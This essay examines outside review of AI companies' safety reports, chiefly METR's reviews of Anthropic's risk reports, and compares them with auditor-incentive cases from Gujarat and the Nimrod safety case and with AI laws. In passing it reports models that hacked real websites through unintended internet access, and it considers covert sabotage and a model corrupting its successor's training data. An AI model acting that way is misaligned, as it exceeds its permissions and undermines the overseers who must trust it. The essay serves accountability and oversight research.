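Anthropic's argument would have had a gap even if the survey had been flawless. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but AI could speed research up enormously without full automation. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

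METR wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report to rely on. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, so it published a second version of the review without its objections on those two points. The second version has no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. The revision made the report more honest, but the evidence was no stronger, because the survey still had 16 participants and its lowest answer still covered 0% to 50%. METR sensibly recommends that people read the original version of its review, since otherwise they would not learn about the corrected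 faults.

### Being right and showing it

A weak method of assessing risk will give the right answer as long as models are safe, just as a smoke detector with a flat battery is right on every day without a fire. To find out whether a report supports its conclusion, a reviewer has to ask how the report would have looked if the conclusion had been false. For example, if Opus 4.6 had been 40% likely to replace an entry-level researcher, well-calibrated employees would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have published the same sentence.

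METR's grading scale makes this distinction harder to see. It calls an objection "critical" only if the problem would make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. The objection that an argument has no evidence behind it could therefore be graded less than critical if METR knew from other sources that the conclusion was true. METR acknowledges that it would have called some of its objections critical without the outside evidence. It would be clearer to give one grade to the conclusion and another to whether the report would convince a reader who knew nothing else. METR's tables come close to this, but none of the labels means "inadequate support for a true conclusion".

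The outside evidence also deserves scrutiny. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. How much such a period can prove depends on the danger. Let *p* be the chance, before release, that a model is dangerous in some way, and let *d* be the chance that such a danger would have become public by now. If nothing has happened, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

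p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose *p* is 10%. If the model could automate a whole field of research, thousands of users would try to make it do so, and someone would probably boast about succeeding. With *d* at 80%, a few months without such a report reduce the chance from 10% to about 2%. But an AI company that automated its own research might keep quiet to protect its lead. If that lowers *d* to 30%, the chance falls only to about 7%. A model that had secretly corrupted its successor's training data might cause no visible trouble until the successor was in use, so *d* might be 5%, and the chance would fall only to about 9.5%.

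The months without incidents therefore gave METR better support for its judgment about ability in May than for its judgment about sabotage in March. Even for ability, a period without incidents gives only a rough bound on the risk, as the rule of three shows.

This evidence also cannot justify the original decision to release the model, because none of it existed at the time. For some models, it will never exist. Anthropic's August report describes a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which the company intends to use only internally. Thousands of outsiders will not be probing it, so the case for its safety has to rest on what Anthropic and its reviewers can find.

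### Insiders, and outsiders without access

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed both sabotage reports. *Sabotage Risk Report*, an unofficial summary of the pilot, says that this team and METR both endorsed the conclusions but raised concerns about particular arguments and the quality of some evidence. Internal reviewers can follow up a suspicion by asking colleagues directly. But their employer wants to release the model, and they must keep working with the people they criticise.

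The two reviews of the pilot were not fully independent. METR received a draft of the internal team's review soon after starting work, so it may have focused on problems the team had raised and paid less attention to those the team had missed. METR presumably learned a good deal from the draft, but it could still have done so if it had written down its own objections before reading it.

Outsiders who see only public documents can check less of the evidence. In September 2026, one group checked Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design a novel chemical or biological weapon. The group agreed that the model had probably not crossed this threshold, but worried that the conclusion depended so much on the subjective judgement of a few people. Some of the expert exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback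 on chemical weapons.

The group also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. The group estimated that human participants had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. Anthropic had not published enough detail for the group to tell whether more resources would have raised the model's score, but a reviewer with access could have asked for a second run to find out.

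Anthropic let outside organisations examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for some other risks, but it disclosed no such examination for chemical and biological weapons. The public critics raised reasonable questions, while METR asked similar questions in private and found a missing answer and an error about training.

### Conceding a point without changing the conclusion

In his commentary on the August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objection and then reaches its conclusion as if it had not.

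One of Anthropic's main claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without revealing it in their notes or actions. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it is concerned that it may be wrong about this, and that many of its other claims would then fail. A concession like that should have a size. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. The overall risk is

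0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

The overall risk is almost six times the risk if the claim holds, and most of it comes from the possibility that the company mentioned and set aside. Anthropic doesn't publish such numbers, so readers can't tell whether it gave that possibility enough weight.

Anthropic argues that it would probably notice if its models were behaving very badly inside the company. But Mowshowitz points out that during one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic also argues that deliberately poisoning a model's training data would be difficult, yet it discloses that badly configured filters had let the same set of unwanted transcripts into its training data again.

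The charge is partly unfair, because the concessions, or the events behind them, did affect the conclusion. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after recent security incidents to allow for greater uncertainty, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz replies that "very low" was never plausible, because Anthropic had separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. The two ratings are indeed inconsistent, and a reviewer can find this kind of error without secret evidence.

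He also says the arguments made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected Anthropic's best case to be stronger. This is a reasonable way to read a safety report, since a company has every reason to include its best arguments. If those are weak, better ones probably do not exist.

Even so, Mowshowitz calls himself a big fan of the report and credits Anthropic for disclosing embarrassing failures it could have hidden. Critics should be careful with such admissions, because if every one is used against the company that makes it, while silent companies escape criticism, companies will learn to admit less. The concessions are useful even when the author draws the wrong conclusion from them, since readers can judge the evidence for themselves.

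Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. The report did include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which raised one of Mowshowitz's concerns about the report's misalignment tests. This review was a useful check, but Claude is an odd choice of critic because the report is about whether models like it can be trusted.

### More access, more redactions

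METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway, at first with less access than before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change during the approval process.

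Anthropic had the same veto over the two reviews published earlier in 2026. If a company can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look too favourable even if every reviewer is honest. The same selection effect made unbiased railway estimates look too low. Anthropic reduced the danger for those two reviews by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if it had never appeared.

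In October 2026 Anthropic went much further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

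The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected such a large acceleration, which suggests the evidence changed the reviewers' minds.

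METR could then show the public very little of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had happened, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the reviews of the two sabotage reports, by contrast, METR had judged Anthropic's redactions small and mostly reasonable.

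The redactions may be justified, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But readers must now trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. They still can't check the hidden evidence themselves. This matters more because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

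The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statement in August, that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, with a private version. According to Brinsa, the private version added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but only "less than two" puts Anthropic clearly below a threshold in its own policy.

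Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view that its models had plausibly crossed this threshold by July. Cotra reports that in the week METR published its assessment, the company wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

There are also signs that the evidence is improving. In March, METR had asked for a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous abilities than a survey of 16 people. The August report includes a test in which models diagnose the causes of past problems in Anthropic's own work. Model 2 solved 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Whether or not METR prompted this, a published score is easier to dispute than a survey answer. But outdated tests remained a problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company's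 best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy, and that the company was less confident in its "low" rating than before.

### Reviewers see what the company shows them

The value of access depends on whether the reviewer can find what the company has not mentioned. For the pilot, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so it could look for contradictions. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published, and it found no substantial inconsistency. If one in five of the relevant employees had known something that contradicted the official answers, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have had a 20% chance of reaching one of them, and ten interviews would have had an 89% chance. Volunteers could be better or worse than a random sample, depending on whether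 worried employees are keen to talk or afraid to.

METR said after the pilot that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and that its methods would not work against a company determined to game the review. Employee-like access should help, because a reviewer who can search internal records does not need to know exactly which question to ask.

A more basic limit is that all three reviews in the table dealt with models customers were already using. They were published about ten, four and nine weeks after their official start. By the time METR's reviews of the August report appeared in October and November, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. There is no public evidence that any of these reviews stopped or delayed a release. They changed documents, exposed a mistake about training and seem to have encouraged better measurement. But METR accepted Anthropic's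 overall risk verdict in all three cases in the table, and nobody yet knows what the company would do if METR rejected one.

A review before release might have produced such a case. METR would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion about automated research if it had not seen evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 went on sale. Before the launch, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information. The answers might well have satisfied it, but Anthropic would have had to provide them while it could still hold the model back. Such a review need not take long, since METR sent Anthropic its first draft on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report after two weeks.

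## Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR could review Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic agreed. A reviewer who depends on a company for fees, access or future work has some of the same reasons as the company's own staff to sound reassuring. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the results.

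### Factories that hired their own auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator.

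The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. But auditors with a reputation for leniency got more work. Plants under this system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

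In two industrial regions, the experiment covered all 473 plants that had to have such an audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts.

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. **Central payment.** A common fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
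3. **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, measured a random 20% of the readings again. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

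The formula for the fourth part averaged an auditor's positive and negative errors together, so readings that were too high could offset readings that were too low. It therefore penalised bias in one direction more than random error.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. In that sample, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Under the new system the figure was about 6%, a fall of 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not only due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

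About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit in any given year, and the new system made no clear difference to that. Some had closed or argued that the rule did not apply to them, but others risked a penalty.

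### Which of the four changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination of four changes would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each.

A simple model shows why the parts are hard to separate. Suppose an auditor saves *c* by inventing the readings instead of taking them. An honest report also brings a chance *d* of losing the client, whose future business is worth *V*. If the auditor cheats, there is a chance *q* that someone finds out, which costs the auditor *L*. Honesty pays when

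qL > c + dV

Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements costs about 26,000 rupees. Suppose the client's future business is worth 50,000 rupees, and an honest report has a 50% chance of losing it. The table shows how large the penalty *L* would have to be to make honest reporting more profitable than dishonest reporting.

| | 1% chance of exposure | 20% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
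| Plant chooses the auditor | 5.1 million rupees | 255,000 rupees |
| Random assignment | 2.6 million rupees | 130,000 rupees |

With these invented figures, the re-checks account for most of the effect. If the client's business were worth ten times as much, random assignment would matter far more. The real values probably differed among auditors.

The model also leaves out bribes. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could undo the effect of a higher official fee by paying the auditor on the side, which is easier when nobody re-checks the readings and the plant has picked the auditor. Random assignment alone would not have been enough either if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements.

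They did find some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. But the bonus can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the highest and lowest fee was 17,500 rupees, less than the 26,000 an auditor could save by inventing the readings. Auditors must also have worried about losing future work or their certificates, or have wanted to do the job properly once someone was paying for it.

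The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. However, Duflo and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern in finance. It compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

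### An independent adviser who did not read the reports

Having someone else pay the reviewer does not help much if the new payer also wants a reassuring answer. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft had carried serious design flaws for decades, and that its safety case had been the best chance to catch them.

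A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared this one for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had recently been part of the ministry, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the making of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

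BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and it did not tell its customer how much work remained. QinetiQ supported signing off the work without having read the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that QinetiQ had been too keen to please its customer, the ministry's Nimrod team. That team had also failed to supervise the work properly. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. NASA's managers had drawn a similar conclusion from the shuttle's safe flights.

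The ministry's team chose and paid QinetiQ to check BAE Systems' work, so the adviser was independent of BAE. But the team wanted a finished safety case. Nobody re-checked QinetiQ's approval, although this would have taken little work. If 40% of the hazards were open, checking five at random would have given about a 92% chance of finding at least one open hazard.

The Nimrod's safety case shows that independent advisers can fail at something much easier than estimating a small probability. Investigators looked at it this closely because 14 people had died, so it can't be used to estimate how often independent advisers fail.

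### The terms on which AI companies accept reviewers

Anthropic's policy has more detailed rules on independence than the Nimrod team seems to have followed. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers need expertise in how tests of AI models can mislead, and reasons to be candid. Anthropic chooses them after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

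The trust can therefore reject a reviewer but not appoint one. The policy does not set fees. Its example of reviewers to avoid is teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 90% of its income from AI companies could fall outside that description, although it would have good reason not to offend them.

The reviewers Anthropic chooses see the report with almost nothing removed, and they may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. But Anthropic can wait up to a week after giving the report to the board and the trust before sending it to the reviewers, who then have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews earlier in future.

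These rules bind Anthropic only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, or when the trust asks for a review. Otherwise, Anthropic says it is working towards outside review and describes it as an experiment, because no well-established organisations do this kind of work.

METR takes no payment, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But it relies on free use of the companies' models for both its research and its assessments, and a company that disliked its conclusions could withdraw that access. In the model of the Indian auditors, *V* would be the value of future access instead of future fees.

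METR has been unusually open about the effects of this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise it ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company provided its most capable internal models and a lot of private information. The companies could decide which of their private information METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the public report or its conclusions. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections in response.

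Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships, and it objected to relatively few redactions for the same reason. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account.

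A silent exit can distort the record, as can a veto over publication. Suppose eight companies start such an exercise and two have alarming findings. If one of those two leaves silently, readers will see alarming findings at one company in seven instead of two in eight. There is no sign that this happened in METR's exercise, but under a rule that allows silent exits, readers would not know if it had.

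### What the law requires

As of December 2026, American laws on AI safety do more to punish false statements than to ensure that anyone independent checks them.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a company's most advanced models. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators added the exemption and reduced the maximum from $10 million while the bill was going through, according to a California Assembly analysis.

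SB 53 does not require an outside assessment. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A company could apparently satisfy the second rule by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

**New York.** The final version of the state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It also prohibits false or misleading statements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds the act's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's, so New York does not require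 an outside assessment either. An earlier version did, but legislators removed the requirement after months of negotiation and heavy pressure from industry (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work* (2026)).

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of these companies. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to have one every year from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act also bans materially false statements, with the same good-faith exception as California's law. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

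Gujarat's old system would have met most of these conditions on paper, except the rule that payment may not depend on the result. Even with that rule, an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The Indian auditors compared plants with legal limits, but the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it.

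**European Union.** The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory whose model could pose the gravest risks must have it evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders, whom the company chooses. The company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

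The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it incorrect or misleading information. This fine applies to what a company tells the Commission, and does not cover everything it tells the public.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal law proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go furthest. It would require large developers to have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The assessor would judge whether the company followed its own rules and whether its safeguards were adequate. It would report at least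 every six months, to the company and the government at the same time.

The company would still choose the assessor, but the government could order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It could also revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Assessors would therefore want to be lenient enough to keep the client but strict enough to keep the licence, and the stronger incentive would depend on how often the government checked their work.

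The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only the reports that companies publish with new models, and only statements that a company knows to be inaccurate or misleading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the sponsors intend the bill to displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that enforcement would rest heavily on one federal appointee, and that the states could not step in if that person did nothing. The bill went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

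All the American bans on false statements target strategic bias. They don't cover an author who sincerely and reasonably underestimates a risk, or a company that publishes the most reassuring of several honest estimates without misleading readers about the rest. The penalties are also small compared with what a launch is worth. In the earlier example, a company earned $100 million by launching a month early, a hundred times California's maximum fine for one violation. A lawsuit would also damage the company's reputation, which may deter it more than the fine.

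### How far this is from Gujarat

The table compares these arrangements with the four parts of the Indian experiment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a row because neither requires an assessor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Does anyone re-check the work? | Does the assessor gain from accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Rarely | Could lose certificate for a false report |
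| Gujarat, new system | Chance | A common fund, at a flat rate | Yes, a random 20% of readings | Yes, through higher fees in the second year |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | No rule | No requirement | Only through reputation |
| METR's 2026 exercise | METR and the companies, by agreement | METR takes no fee | No requirement | Only through reputation |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No assessor required | – | – | – |
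| Illinois, from 2028 | The company | The company, whatever the result | No requirement | Only through reputation |
| EU code and AI Act | The company | Usually the company | The Commission can order an evaluation | Only through reputation |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The government can order one | Could lose licence over a model it approved |

None of the AI arrangements takes the choice of assessor away from the company, and none pays assessors from a common fund. Public money pays for some testing, such as that done by the British government's institute, but the institute generally tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies. Outside audits no longer seem very controversial. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has said federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense". Companies might be less willing to accept an auditor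 chosen by lot.

### Could AI audits copy the experiment?

The companies' most likely objection would be secrecy. An auditor who measures waste water learns little that a rival could use, but someone who examines an unreleased AI model may learn how to build one. A company therefore has reason to refuse an assessor who might later work for a competitor. One compromise would be to let the company reject an assigned assessor for a stated conflict of interest, but not choose the replacement.

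Secrecy rules can also hinder re-checks. The Illinois General Assembly lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and entitles state officials only to a redacted report. A second auditor might then be unable to reconstruct what the first one did. The U.S. House of Representatives bill is better on this point because it would require licensed assessors to keep their supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the government on request.

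Another difficulty is the shortage of qualified assessors. The Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, and more of them wanted to take part than it needed. If only three organisations can assess an advanced AI model, a lottery offers less protection, but it still helps because a company would get the most lenient assessor a third of the time instead of choosing it every time. A lottery may also assign a biology specialist to a cybersecurity problem, so each subject would need a separate one.

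Central payment can't remove the conflict of interest that arises when assessors might later work for the companies they review. The field is small, and many people who understand these models have worked at the companies or could work there next. Analysts who covered banks favoured the ones that might hire them. Requiring assessors to wait before joining a company they had reviewed would help, though it would also discourage some good people from becoming assessors. American legislators seem aware that there are few assessors. The federal bill would require a yearly report on whether there are enough licensed assessors and how independent they are, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar system is feasible.

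The most serious objection is that nobody can cheaply measure the risk of a catastrophe a second time. The Indian re-checks worked because a second team could collect another sample and get a result within days. If an assessor puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, a second assessor can produce another estimate, but there is no measurement to check either estimate against.

The facts behind the estimate are easier to check, as the case of Anthropic's switched-off filters showed. A second team could also repeat a capability test, try to break the safeguards or count the answers to a staff survey. In one way this is easier than checking a factory, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day. If a safety report contains 30 checkable statements, three of them false, an outside team that re-checks six at random has about a 50% chance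 of finding at least one false statement. If the next report is equally flawed and is checked the same way, the chance of finding at least one across the two reports is about 75%.

Paying for accuracy would be riskier for AI than it was in Gujarat, where both teams used the same standard methods to measure pollution. When a second team gets a higher score from an AI model, the first team may have made an error, or the second may have had better tools and more time. A bonus for matching the re-check would then reward both teams for using the same easy method, even if that method made the model look safer than it is. It would be better to give the second team more time and computing power than the first, and to pay the first team a bonus when its published range for the model's ability includes the second team's result. The organiser would also have to penalise wide ranges, because otherwise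 a team could earn the bonus by publishing a range of 0% to 100%.
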